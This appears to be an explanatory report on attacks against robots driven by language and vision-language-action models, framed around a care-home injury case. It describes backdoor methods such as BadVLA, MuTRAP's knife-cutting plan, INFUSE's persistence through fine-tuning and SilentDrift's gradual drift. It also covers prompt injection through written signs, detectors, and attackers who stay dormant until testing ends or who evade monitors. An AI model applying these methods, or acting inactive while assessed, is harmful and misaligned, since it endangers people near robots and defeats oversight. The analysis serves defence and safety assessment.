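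A useful robot should respond to a wet-floor sign or a name on a door, so a manufacturer cannot solve the problem by making it ignore all written text. The robot has to distinguish information from orders, and a sign can contain both. Surve and colleagues recommend limiting what a person can ask a robot to do based on a verified session, so that words from an unknown source cannot start an action. This would help against strangers' voices and notices, but a care-home robot also has to respond to residents and visitors who have not logged in.

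### How a backdoor works

To plant a backdoor, an attacker must influence the model's training. They might supply some of the data, run the training as a paid service, or publish a ready-made model that others build on. In the simplest version, they add training examples that pair a trigger, such as a particular object or word, with an unwanted action. The model learns this connection along with its normal tasks.

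In the adversarial-input problem above, the attacker can change only δ, because the model is fixed. A backdoor attacker can also change the model's parameters, written θ, and is therefore free to choose an ordinary object as the trigger. *BadVLA* expresses the attacker's aim as making the following quantity small, on average, over the training examples:

L = −log f_θ(a* | x) + λ log f_θ(a* | x + δ)

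Here x is the image and instruction together, a* is the correct action, and f_θ(a* | x) is the probability the model assigns to that action. The first term is small when the model is likely to act correctly on ordinary input, and the second is small when the trigger δ makes the correct action unlikely. The positive number λ sets how much weight the attacker gives the second term.

Researchers measure these two aims separately. The attack success rate is the share of trials with the trigger in which the attack has its intended effect. Performance without the trigger measures how well the model does its ordinary work. The attacker needs both to be high. If ordinary performance drops, the buyer is likely to reject the model before it reaches a robot, and a low attack success rate makes the trigger unreliable.

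Crude poisoning can damage a robot's model so badly that nobody would deploy it. *BadVLA* reports that two simpler poisoning methods left the robot unable to complete any task, with or without the trigger.

### MuTRAP, a backdoor in a task planner

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), a Binghamton University paper accepted for the robotics conference IROS 2026, demonstrates a backdoor attack on robot planners that turn a request such as "make coffee" into a list of steps. In its set-up, many robots share one large language model on a central server. Each robot adds a soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers that adapts the general model to household tasks. The attacker either supplies the data for training the soft prompt or controls that training, but cannot tamper with the central model or the robot's hardware.

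The researchers used an optimisation program to find made-up words that would work well as triggers. For each trigger, they added the word to a tenth of the training requests and paired those requests with a harmful plan, in which a kitchen robot finds a knife, picks it up and cuts a person's hand. Once the robot is in use, the attacker has to get one of these words into a request, which a visitor to a care home might do if they can speak to the robot.

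Across seven openly available language models with two triggers each, the attack success rate ranged from 97.3 to 100 per cent. Without a trigger, 99.4 to 100 per cent of the output was free of the harmful steps. These rates describe written plans, and Al Nahian and colleagues gave partial credit. A plan with only the steps of finding and picking up the knife would have scored two-thirds, even though those steps would not have injured anyone.

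They also ran plans for six harmless tasks in a household simulator to see whether the backdoor damaged ordinary work. Average success rose slightly for all five models, for example from 68.8 to 70.7 per cent with Llama-2-7B, but success on individual tasks changed widely in both directions. With the same model, success at working on a computer fell from 96.9 to 61.5 per cent, while success at watching television rose from 4.7 to 50.8 per cent. An owner who compared the planner with a clean version task by task might have noticed a change, but most owners have no clean version.

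The main advance over earlier backdoors was the number of triggers. With ten triggers taken from earlier papers or chosen at random, the model often produced the harmful plan after words that were not triggers, up to 71.6 per cent of the time. This would soon expose the backdoor. With ten optimised triggers, this false activation rate was 2.5 per cent, and even the weakest trigger worked 97.5 per cent of the time. Different triggers could also start different harmful plans.

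The researchers demonstrated the knife plan on a physical robot, an arm on a wheeled base, using a toy knife and a toy hand. A robot can therefore carry out such a plan, but the researchers did not report how often the robot succeeded. They tested only household tasks and language models that were small by current standards, with at most eight billion parameters, and could not test proprietary models.

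### Backdoors in models that control movement

A planner's output is at least readable. With a vision-language-action model, there may be no list of steps for anyone to inspect.

The attack in *BadVLA* has two stages. The attacker first retrains the part of the model that processes images, so that adding the trigger to a picture greatly changes the internal values it produces. The similarity between the values with and without the trigger fell from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The attacker then freezes that part and trains the rest on clean data. When the trigger appears, the part that chooses actions receives values unlike any in its training, and the arm gradually drifts off course. With a coloured block, a mug or a stick as the trigger, average attack success was between 96.1 and 98.3 per cent in the LIBERO simulator, a standard set of tabletop tasks.

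"Success" here means that the robot failed at its task. The score combines the two measures described above:

score = (1 − S_t / B_t) × (S_c / B_c)

S is the task success rate of the model with the backdoor, and B is that of a normal model. The letter t marks trials with the trigger, and c marks trials without it. The result cannot exceed 100 per cent. Missing a cup and hitting a person count equally as failures, and *BadVLA* does not establish whether an attacker could choose the robot's movement.

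*TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, describes two later and more specific attacks. GoBA uses a physical object to redirect the robot towards a goal the attacker chose. DropVLA makes the robot open its gripper when a certain word in the instruction coincides with a red dot in the image. Dropping a hot drink this way would be enough to injure a resident. None of these experiments involved a humanoid swinging its arm at a person, so variant D goes a step beyond what researchers have shown.

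Companies commonly fine-tune a published model, training it further on data from their own robot and tasks. *BadVLA* reports that its backdoor survived fine-tuning, with average scores above 90 per cent. Zhou and colleagues tested the same attack and found much lower scores. They attribute the difference to the earlier work's assumption that the attacker could influence the user's own training.

Their own attack, INFUSE, does not need that influence. They measured which parts of a model change least during fine-tuning and planted the backdoor only there. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce actions. The table gives the scores after the user trained the model on clean data.

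| Model and setting | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, simulation | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| π0.5, simulation | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA-4B, simulation | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA on a Franka arm in a laboratory | 36.6% | 79.8% |

The last row reports tests on a real arm, where the model with the INFUSE backdoor completed only 28.3 per cent of its tasks without the trigger, about the same as a normal model. With the trigger, such as a blue mug, it completed roughly 5 per cent. The trigger clearly had an effect, but the robot failed most of the time anyway, so someone watching it miss a bottle would have had little reason to suspect an attack. The simulation results are better evidence of what the backdoor would do to a product good enough to sell, because the normal OpenVLA model succeeded more than 93 per cent of the time in simulation.

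In variant D, the manufacturer probably trained the supplier's model further on its own robot. If the attacker used a method like INFUSE, that training would not have protected the resident.

### Checking a plan before the robot acts

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for task planners in which a separate language model judges whether a plan is harmful. PROTEA first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from the description of the room. The judge then examines one action at a time. After each action it accepts, a language model updates a record of where things are and what state they are in. This record is meant to catch harm that no single step reveals, as when a robot pours bleach into a cup, puts the cup down and later serves coffee in it.

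The researchers built their test set by inserting 91 kinds of harmful behaviour into 750 ordinary household plans. The harmful steps came together at the start or end of the plan in the easy cases, and were separated by at least five harmless steps in the hard ones. They measured the judge's recall, which is the share of harmful plans it catches, and its precision, which is the share of its alarms that are correct.

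Six language models judged each plan as a whole, without PROTEA's additions. All six had precision of at least 90 per cent, but their recall ranged from 50.7 per cent for Phi-4 to 95.5 per cent for Grok-3-mini. Model size did not explain the difference. Removing irrelevant objects raised the recall of the three weaker judges by up to about 30 per cent on medium and hard plans, and PROTEA's step-by-step method helped them further.

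The three stronger judges did worse with the step-by-step method. Grok-3-mini's precision fell from 92.9 to 68.9 per cent, so nearly a third of its alarms were false, while its recall hardly changed. When they looked at one action at a time, these models treated a robot's approach to a rubbish bin as a threat and confused waste with harm. Altaweel and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the method to suit the judge. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

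False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in a care home than in the test. Almost every plan in a care home is harmless, so most of a judge's alarms would be false even if it rarely made mistakes. Staff who keep having to restart the robot may begin to override the judge. The judges had the most trouble with plans that lose or throw away important items. In a demonstration, a real robot arm following such a plan threw away a container of medicine, but this did not measure how often the judges detect these plans.

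The same group built both systems but tested PROTEA on plans with inserted harm, not on plans that MuTRAP produced. A good judge might catch the knife plan because its harmful steps are close together, but this is a guess. The group also did not test PROTEA against an attacker who adjusts plans until a particular judge accepts them. PROTEA also needs a readable plan. In the care-home case, the plan might say only that the robot should carry a tray to a table. A judge could approve that plan and miss the swing of the arm, because the layers below the planner produce it.

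### Monitoring a model for signs of a trigger

For vision-language-action models, researchers have tried to recognise a trigger from its effect inside the model. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, noticed that the model is normally more certain about some areas of an image than others, but a trigger makes its uncertainty unusually even. Their program learns the normal pattern from a few clean runs. When the pattern looks wrong, it covers small areas of the image one at a time and checks whether the abnormality disappears. If it does, the program fills in that area with plausible background and passes the repaired image to the model.

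In simulation, this method cut the average success rate of the BadVLA attack from 100 to 7.0 per cent, while success on ordinary tasks fell by at most 1.2 percentage points in any of four groups of tasks. The method needs access to the model's internal values, which the manufacturer of a closed product would have but a care home leasing it would not.

Fu and colleagues designed TrustVLA for triggers that occupy a small, separate part of the image. They do not promise recovery if the trigger is inseparable from an object the robot has to handle, or if the attacker adapts to the defence. In Variant D the trigger is inseparable in this way, because it is an everyday object on the tray and painting over it would hide something the robot is carrying. TrustVLA is then supposed to enter a safe state, but stopping a walking humanoid can make it fall.

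*TMT* takes a related approach and tests it on tasks new to the detector. The detector learns what a model's internal values look like during clean runs and how they normally change from one layer to the next. In simulation it detected 100 per cent of runs with the BadVLA trigger, 83.43 per cent with GoBA and 73.6 per cent with DropVLA. The false-alarm rates on clean runs were 0.57, 8.57 and 0 per cent respectively. On a real robot arm performing four tasks, it detected every triggered run without a false alarm.

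At a false-alarm rate of 8.57 per cent, a robot that carries out 50 tasks a day would stop wrongly about four times a day. An alarm at any point in a run counts as a detection, even if the gripper has already opened. TMT selects the layers it monitors after it has flagged and confirmed a first triggered run, so part of its performance depends on having already caught the backdoor once.

Attackers can also redesign backdoors to evade detection. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) reports redesigned backdoors that cut one general-purpose anomaly detector's detection rate from between 96 and 98 per cent to between 1 and 18 per cent. This is a reason to distrust any detection rate measured only against attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. It does not show that TrustVLA or TMT would fail, because the detector was a different one.

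### Why a patch may not be enough

A learned model rarely has a single faulty line to correct. In the BadVLA attack, the unwanted behaviour comes from the way many parameters process an image together, and each of them also contributes to the robot's normal behaviour. The flaw that made Unitree's robots run text from a Wi-Fi form as a command was easier to correct. An engineer could find the program responsible, make it check the text and send out a new version, and anyone could then repeat the old attack to confirm that it no longer worked.

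Simple countermeasures can worsen a robot's normal performance without stopping the attack. Fu and colleagues added random noise to the camera images to try to blur the BadVLA trigger. On the longest tasks, the normal success rate fell from 94 to 85 per cent, while the attack still succeeded every time. When Zhou and colleagues reset up to a fifth of the model's modules to remove INFUSE, the attack score fell only from 95.3 to 90.4 per cent.

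Retraining can work if the defender knows the trigger. *TMT* describes training the model on pairs of scenes, identical except that one contains the trigger, so that it acts in both as it would in the clean one. In simulation, task success with the trigger present rose to between 92.2 and 95.5 per cent, and success without it changed by no more than 2.2 percentage points. A soft prompt like the one in MuTRAP should be even easier to fix, because the central model is clean and the owner can discard the prompt, which is a small set of numbers, and train a new one on trusted data.

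Both repairs require someone to discover the backdoor first. After the injury in variant D, investigators might identify the object on the tray as the trigger, and the manufacturer could train the model to ignore it. But the model might also respond to other objects, so they could not conclude that it was safe. Al Nahian and colleagues put 20 triggers into one planner, and even the weakest had a success rate of 98.1 per cent.

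Protection outside the model does not require anyone to know the trigger. Surve and colleagues recommend hard limits in the layer that controls movement, and checks on sensor data before planning begins. Limiting how fast an arm may move near people would reduce the force of a blow, whether it resulted from a notice, a hidden trigger or an ordinary mistake. It would also slow the robot down in a crowded building. In variant A, an attacker with root access might be able to remove the limit, unless the manufacturer had built it into hardware that the robot's main computer cannot change.

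## What attacks do to predictability

Carers who have watched a robot deliver trays for six months expect the next delivery to go the same way. In variant D of the care-home case they were wrong. The robot's good record was genuine, but the attack had made it a much less reliable guide to how the robot would behave in future.

### Predictable to whom, and from what evidence

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which a predictor can anticipate measurable outcomes, such as success or safety. The predictor may be a person, the AI system itself (using its own confidence estimates) or a separate program trained on past results. Predictability therefore depends on the predictor, the outcome, and the evidence and resources the predictor can use. For example, an engineer with a robot's logs may be able to predict what it will do, even if the resident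 beside it cannot.

In simplified form, the paper measures unpredictability as:

Q = min over p̂ in F of E[S(p̂(V | i), v)]

Here i is the situation, V is the outcome in question, and v is what actually happens. F is the set of prediction methods p̂ that the predictor has the means to use, and E is the average over the situations the robot meets. S is a penalty for bad predictions, commonly the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and always predicting "50 per cent" gives a score of 0.25.

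How predictable a poisoned robot is depends on what the predictor knows about the attack. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports an experiment in which a real robot arm was trained on 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones for each of four tasks, with an extra blue cup as the trigger. The arm completed 48 of 80 runs without the cup and 8 of 80 with it. An owner who knew only the clean record would predict a 60 per cent chance of success. On the runs with the cup, that prediction would get a Brier score of 0.34, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50 per cent. Someone who knew what the cup did would predict 10 per cent and score 0.09 on the same runs.

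Reliability, the extent to which a system does its job without failing, is different from predictability. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) points out that failure can be predictable. If a robot always drops spoons, carers can hand out the spoons themselves. Explainability concerns why something happened. In variant A, investigators might explain the injury completely from the robot's logs, though nobody in the care home could have predicted it. Carers may also learn to predict that a robot will stall on dark carpet without knowing why.

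Learned models also make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs when nobody is attacking them. *SafeStage* (2026) tested four models that control robots and found that in 23.9 per cent of all runs the robot completed its task while breaking a safety requirement. A record of completed tasks can therefore overstate safety. Ordinary unfamiliar inputs turn up regardless of how well the model handles them, and a longer trial in the same building will include more of them. An attacker, however, looks for the inputs that the model handles worst and can present them when they will do the most damage.

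### The argument from a good record

The case against relying on a robot's record has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Past performance supports a prediction only as far as future conditions resemble those in the record.
2. An attacker can choose conditions that do not resemble them.
3. So where an attack is possible, a good record supports less than it seems to.

Engineers already accept that evidence of reliability depends on the conditions in which it was gathered. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a self-driving car that has driven through winter without a failure and now has to drive in summer. In their worked example, the assessors are 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. On cautious assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are then worth about 120 summer ones,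 and further winter driving adds less and less. Assessors can give even this reduced credit only if they have a reason, such as weather statistics, to think the new conditions are no worse. They have no such reason when an attacker chooses the conditions, because the attacker is looking for worse ones.

Predictions about a robot can draw on its design as well as its past performance. An engineer who knows a motor's maximum force can predict the hardest blow the robot could deliver, even in untested conditions. Testers can also stage attacks, which adds some hostile conditions to the performance record. This helps most against attacks that resemble the staged ones.

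An attacker can choose when to interfere as well as under what conditions. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proved that if an attacker stays inactive throughout an assessment, the results are the same as those of an unattacked system, so no analysis of them can reveal the attacker. He then simulated robots that plan their movements together using language models. In 9 of 40 ordinary episodes, the plans brought the robots closer together than a set threshold. When an attacker began interfering after the assessment, this happened in 34 of the 36 later episodes that could be scored. These figures count planned distances below the threshold, not collisions.

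The robots had passed after only three good episodes. A stricter test would have required far more testing and still not have stopped an attacker who was prepared to wait. For a second simulated scenario, Singh calculated that ruling out a one-point rise in the event rate would take about 22,942 trials, when only 40 were available. An attacker also doesn't need to know exactly when testing ends. In an experiment with software agents, a language model controlling the attack received only unreliable hints about this. Its average estimate of the chance that testing was over was 7 per cent during the tests and 74 per cent afterwards.

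None of this implies that a robot with a good record is likely to hurt someone. Let a be the share of tasks under attack, p₀ the chance of a dangerous failure without an attack, and p₁ the chance with one. The overall chance is:

p = (1 − a)p₀ + a·p₁

The record is evidence about p₀. If attacks are very rare, p may still be low, and the lack of publicly reported injuries from hacked robots gives some support to that view. But a depends on what people decide to do. *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) models attackers as players in a game who choose their moves with the defender's in mind. If someone publishes an easy method of attack, a can rise quickly without any change to the robot.

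### Zero failures in n tests

Suppose the care home's robot has delivered 3,000 trays without a dangerous failure. If each delivery is independent and has the same chance p of such a failure, the chance of seeing none in n deliveries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 3,000 deliveries the limit is 1 in 1,000. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a simulated control task, where about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to set a limit of 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence.

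The calculation assumes that the 3,000 deliveries are a fair sample of what the robot will meet. If the trigger was never on a tray, they put an upper limit of 0.001 on p₀ but give no information about p₁. If p₁ is 0.9 and the attacker gets the trigger onto one tray in ten, the overall chance of a dangerous failure is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.9, or about 9 per cent, some ninety times that limit. Another 3,000 clean deliveries would halve the limit on p₀ but barely change the overall chance.

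A trigger that is common in daily life might appear in testing by accident. If the object is on one tray in 10,000, there is about a 26 per cent chance that 3,000 deliveries will include it at least once. If it is on one tray in 100, they almost certainly will. The attacker therefore needs something rare in the tests but easy to supply later.

### Ten thousand robots with one flaw

Suppose that a manufacturer has 10,000 robots in use, and that each fails dangerously once in a million hours on average. The fleet then has an average of one dangerous failure every 100 hours. If the failures are independent, two or more will fall in the same hour only about once in 20,000 hours (a little over two years). The manufacturer can usually investigate one failure, and perhaps correct its cause, before the next.

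A shared flaw removes the spacing between failures. If a fleet of 10,000 robots never fails by accident, but an attacker makes all of them fail together once in a million hours (about 114 years), each robot still averages one failure per million hours and the fleet still averages one per 100 hours. But the 10,000 failures now come at once, with no early cases to learn from and perhaps more injuries than local ambulances can handle.

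A single robot's failure rate cannot distinguish these two fleets. Adding up the fleet's working hours does not help much either. Ten thousand robots accumulate a million hours in just over four days, but if they all run the same software, they have tested the same flaw under much the same conditions 10,000 times.

Real attacks would probably not reach every machine. Fewer than half of the Shark vacuums counted in one cloud region replied to the researcher's probe. A wormable flaw would spread only between robots that came within range of each other. Manufacturers can also limit what robots have in common. Sabouri notes that Boston Dynamics gives each of its Spot robot dogs its own cryptographic keys, though separate keys would not help if every robot had the same backdoored model. A faulty update can disable a whole fleet by accident, but an attacker can wait until the failure would do the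 most harm.

### A robot that is predictable to its attacker

An attacker with root access may know exactly which way a hijacked robot's arm will swing, because the attacker sent the command. The robot can therefore be predictable to the attacker but not to the carer. This fits the definition, since the attacker has evidence that the carer lacks. A compromised robot may also move smoothly and with an obvious purpose, rather than erratically as people often imagine, so steady movement is not evidence that a robot is secure.

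Attackers do not always have such precise control. In the blue-cup experiment, the poisoned demonstrations taught the arm to put the cup on a white plate instead of doing its task. The arm did this in 46 of 80 runs but failed at its original task in 72, so the attack disrupted the task much more reliably than it produced the intended movement.

The attacker's knowledge does not reassure the resident, and the attacker can use it to time an injury. But others can learn some of what the attacker knows, for example by identifying the trigger in variant D.

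### An independent safety stop

A more practical objection is that people may not need to predict a robot's movements if something else limits the harm. A carer who cannot tell where the robot's arm will go next may still know that it will stop before hitting anyone hard. Under the definition, the carer can predict the severity of an injury without being able to predict the movement.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a 2020 study of autonomous vehicles, suggests that a subsystem that only has to stop a vehicle safely is relatively simple and could possibly do without learned models. Engineers could then verify it by conventional methods, and their confidence would rest on its design rather than on a long record of good behaviour.

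A robot's safety stop has to be independent of whatever an attacker controls. Zhu and colleagues describe an attack on the MiR-100, a wheeled robot that carries loads of up to 250 kg. Its laser scanners sent signals to a separate safety controller, which cut power to the motors when something was too close. But that controller was on the robot's internal network, and both the Wi-Fi and the controller still had default passwords. Researchers could remotely replace the safety program so that the robot detected obstacles but didn't stop for them. They could disable the emergency stop the same way. The manufacturer has since fixed the flaw.

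Stopping also has to be safe, and it may not be for a walking humanoid. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds that it may not be safe for a robot carrying a load, and warns that backup components may share software, power or communications and so fail together. The objection therefore holds for some robots but not others. A slow, wheeled robot with a stop that nobody can reprogram over the network could keep harm within known limits whatever its learned model did, but this is harder to promise for the care home's humanoid.

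### Detecting an attack while the robot works

Intrusion detection looks for signs of an attacker in a robot's network traffic or software. Runtime monitoring checks the robot's inputs, internal values or results as it works. Both supply new evidence after testing has ended, so an attacker cannot avoid them just by waiting until the tests are over.

Sabouri cites an intrusion detector for ROS 2 that classified traffic with 97.1 per cent accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 1.8 per cent. At that rate, checking the traffic once a minute would produce about 26 false alarms a day. Sabouri regards such figures as upper bounds on performance because the detectors learned from generic robot traffic. A walking robot's messages change with its gait, its load and the ground, and no public data set covers this for four-legged robots. The detector's results, like the robot's, depend on the conditions of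 its tests. The detector might spot the intruder in variants A and B, but in variant C the malicious notice arrives as an ordinary camera image.

Checks on a particular sensor can be very effective against the attack they were built for. Sabouri describes CARLO, which tests whether an object in laser data blocks the view behind it as a solid object would. On data from self-driving cars, it cut the success rate of attacks using false laser signals from 80 to 2.3 per cent. Nobody has tried it on four-legged robots, whose scanners sit lower and shake with every step.

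Monitors inside the learned model detect some attacks much more reliably than others. *TMT* compared its own detector with ten others, including TrustVLA. On simulated tasks that were new to the detectors, TrustVLA caught every run with the BadVLA trigger. Against GoBA, whose individual movements can look normal, it caught 18 per cent of attacked runs and raised false alarms in about half the clean ones. TMT did much better, but its detection rate for DropVLA fell from 100 per cent on tasks it had been trained on to 73.6 per cent on new ones. Its result on a real robot arm was perfect, but it came from only 60 runs, 30 on each of two tasks. By the 3/n rule, that is still compatible with a miss rate of 5 per cent.

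Detection can also come too late. On the new DropVLA tasks, TMT's first alarm came on average almost six planning cycles after the trigger appeared. Many models plan a batch of movements from one camera image and carry it out before planning again. *SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that exploits this, since an error of 1 millimetre per step grows to 5 centimetres over a batch of 50 steps. The attack introduces the error gradually to avoid the sudden jumps that motion monitors check for. It succeeded 93.2 per cent of the time in simulation.

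*RESCUE* (2026) recommends judging a monitor together with the action it triggers. Singh did this for software agents, using a monitor that counted security violations and permanently shut an agent down when there were too many. Over 24 assigned tasks, average violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81, even though the attacker knew the monitor's rule and its current reading. The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 deployments without an attack. Part of the drop in violations occurred because the agents carried out only about 12 of the tasks. Violations per task carried out fell from 0.5 to about 0.31. The method also depends on truthful reports of what happened, which an attacker with root access might falsify. It permits some violations before the shutdown, and in a care home, a robot's first violation could break a resident's hip.

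### Limiting movement without detecting the attack

A safety filter sits between the model and the motors and changes dangerous commands, whatever caused them. Sabouri describes a common type, which solves this problem at each moment:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The model outputs the command u_des, and the filter sends the closest command u that meets the condition. The function h measures the robot's safety margin in state x, for example its distance from the nearest person minus a required gap, and ḣ is the margin's rate of change. The function α limits how quickly the margin may shrink, so the robot has to slow down as it gets closer to danger.

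Recent results are encouraging, though they come from tests without attackers. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) raised the rate at which a simulated arm avoided collisions from 23.1 to 91.2 per cent, and its filter was also run on a real arm among moving obstacles. Collisions are harder to prevent when hazards move. The filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) cut the share of runs with a collision from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent, with no significant change in how often the robot completed its task. That is still far too many collisions for a building full of frail people.

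Such a filter should also reduce harm in variant D, but only if it correctly estimates where people are. Wilkinson and colleagues compute this estimate from the robot's perception data, so an attacker who falsifies that data could hide a resident from the filter. The filter would also need its own hardware and sensors to withstand an attacker with root access.

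## Calibrated trust in a robot that may be compromised

A carer cannot inspect a robot's safety filter or find out how many attacks its monitor misses, but still has to decide, several times a day, whether to let the robot carry a tray past a resident with a walking frame. People make such decisions partly on trust, and an attack can leave that trust far from what the robot's actual condition warrants.

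### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, whose definitions many later experiments adopt, describes trust as an attitude. Someone who trusts a machine expects it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be worse off if it fails. Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, namely how well and reliably it performs. Reliance is behaviour, such as handing the robot a tray.

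Trust influences whether people rely on a robot, but does not determine it. A carer who doubts the robot may use it anyway on a short-staffed night, and one who trusts it completely may still carry the tray themselves because that is quicker. Most of the experiments below measured what people did, so they are only indirect evidence of trust.

Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the machine can do. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of what the machine can do, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Calibrated trust matches what the machine can be relied on to do. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, even when that means less trust.

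Calibrated trust also has to keep up with changes in the robot. A carer might reasonably let the robot fetch towels but keep it away from the stairs, because it is better at one task than the other, and an attentive carer can learn that difference. Adjusting to an attack is much harder, because a stranger may take control of a robot that was safe a few hours earlier without any visible change.

According to Lee and See, people base their trust in a machine on its past performance, the process it follows, and the purpose its designers intended. A hijacked robot keeps its good record, although that record now proves little, and most of its software may run as before. But the robot now serves the attacker's purpose. Carers are unlikely to see this change, because they usually judge a robot's purpose from who made it and where it works, which stay the same after a break-in.

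### What the carer is trusting

A carer who says "I trust the robot" is relying on several parties. In variant A of the care-home case, the misplaced trust was in the care home, which had not installed the patch. In variant B, it was in the manufacturer. In variant D, it was partly in a supplier the carer had probably never heard of. These differences matter in practice because switching to another brand of robot would not help a care home that does not install patches.

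The network is unusual because a carer may not know that the robot uses one. The carer depends on the Wi-Fi to keep strangers out but has no attitude towards it, which in Lee and See's terms is reliance without trust. The same is true of the notice in variant C. Everyone who could put up a sign in that room had some influence over the robot, and nobody had considered whether to trust them.

Residents are in an even weaker position than staff, because they bear the risk of injury but staff decide where the robot goes. Lee and See use the term "meta trust" for confidence that other people's trust in a machine is appropriate, and residents must rely mostly on this. Their confidence can be well founded if staff have good information about the robot, but it does not make the robot any safer if staff have none.

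People often trust a role rather than an individual. Lee and See give the example of engineers, whom the public trusts because of the training and regulation behind the job. A safety certificate could give people a similar reason to trust robots, if it covered cyberattacks.

### Security as the foundation of trust

Haskard and Herath (2025), in *Secure Robotics*, propose treating safety, trust and cybersecurity as a single problem, and describe security as crucial to establishing and maintaining people's trust. Morgan, Herath and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Safety, Trust, Psychosocial, Legal, and Economic Impact of Cyber Attacks*, go further, calling security the "non-negotiable foundation upon which both Trust and Safety are built" and writing that a breach can erode trust immediately and possibly permanently. Their paper outlines a conference workshop and reports no data, so their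 claims need testing against other evidence.

The claim that a robot cannot be safe unless it is secure is nearly right. The attack on the MiR-100's safety controller showed that a robot's safety can depend on its security. But a robot too light and slow to hurt anyone would remain physically safe with no security at all, and a force limit built into the hardware could protect people from a heavier one. Someone defending the claim might answer that a limit nobody can change over the network is itself a security measure. That seems fair, but it narrows the claim to the parts of a robot that prevent injury, since an intruder who controlled only the robot's music player could not physically hurt anyone.

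Nor is security enough for safety, since the robots in the SafeStage tests sometimes broke safety requirements with nobody attacking them.

The claim that trust depends on security could mean that people's trust does depend on it, or that it should. The first reading is hard to reconcile with the experiments. People hardly mentioned security when they followed robots, let them into buildings and took their medical advice, and a simulated ransomware attack made little difference to drivers' average trust scores.

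The second reading is more plausible. A carer who has no idea whether strangers can take control of a robot has no good reason to expect it to keep behaving as it has. How much this matters depends on the job. Fetching towels from an empty corridor requires much less assurance than helping someone out of bed.

### Trust that stays too high after a hidden attack

A person overtrusts a robot when they trust it to do more than it can currently be relied on to do, and distrusts it when they trust it to do less. A hidden attack reduces what the robot can be relied on to do without changing the person's trust, so a carer whose trust was well calibrated in the morning may overtrust the robot by the afternoon without having made any mistake. A visible but harmless attack can lower a person's trust even though the robot is as reliable as before.

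*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on overtrust, which used artificial smoke and a fire alarm. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. A hidden researcher steered a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" as it led volunteers one at a time to a conference room. It took some of them into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. With several others it stopped, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. Smoke then filled the hallway, and the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteers had entered through.

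All 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had seen it perform badly. In some trials of the whole project, which involved 42 volunteers, the robot also made obvious errors during the emergency. People then began to question its directions, but some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, by contrast, people refused to trust a robot that had made mistakes. The finding may therefore apply to a care home during a fire but not at an ordinary lunchtime. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a smoke alarm was set off around 112 unsuspecting people, and 95.28 per cent followed a robot to a more distant and less familiar exit. This is weaker evidence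 of overtrust, because following a working evacuation robot may be sensible.

*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people would let a robot through a locked door. The researchers put a small wheeled robot outside two Harvard dormitories, where signs told residents not to let strangers in. The robot asked passers-by to open the door, while a hidden operator controlled it and chose its replies.

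| Robot's appearance | People on their own who let it in | Groups that let it in |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Carrying cookies for an invented delivery company | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

Most people who were alone let the robot in when it carried a box of cookies and displayed a logo. One group asked whether it had a swipe card and let it in even though it only repeated its request. The 72 trials also included some in which the robot asked to be let out. In 15 of the 72, somebody mentioned that it might be a bomb, and in 13 of those 15 they helped it anyway. However, some people mentioned the bomb only in the interview afterwards, when the researchers asked about their concerns, so they may not have been thinking of it at the door.

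Booth and colleagues counted every successful entry as overtrust, but some students may have been polite or amused, and one said she helped only to share the video. People also hold doors open for other people. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The dormitory experiment had no human visitor for comparison, so it does not show that robots get in more easily than people.

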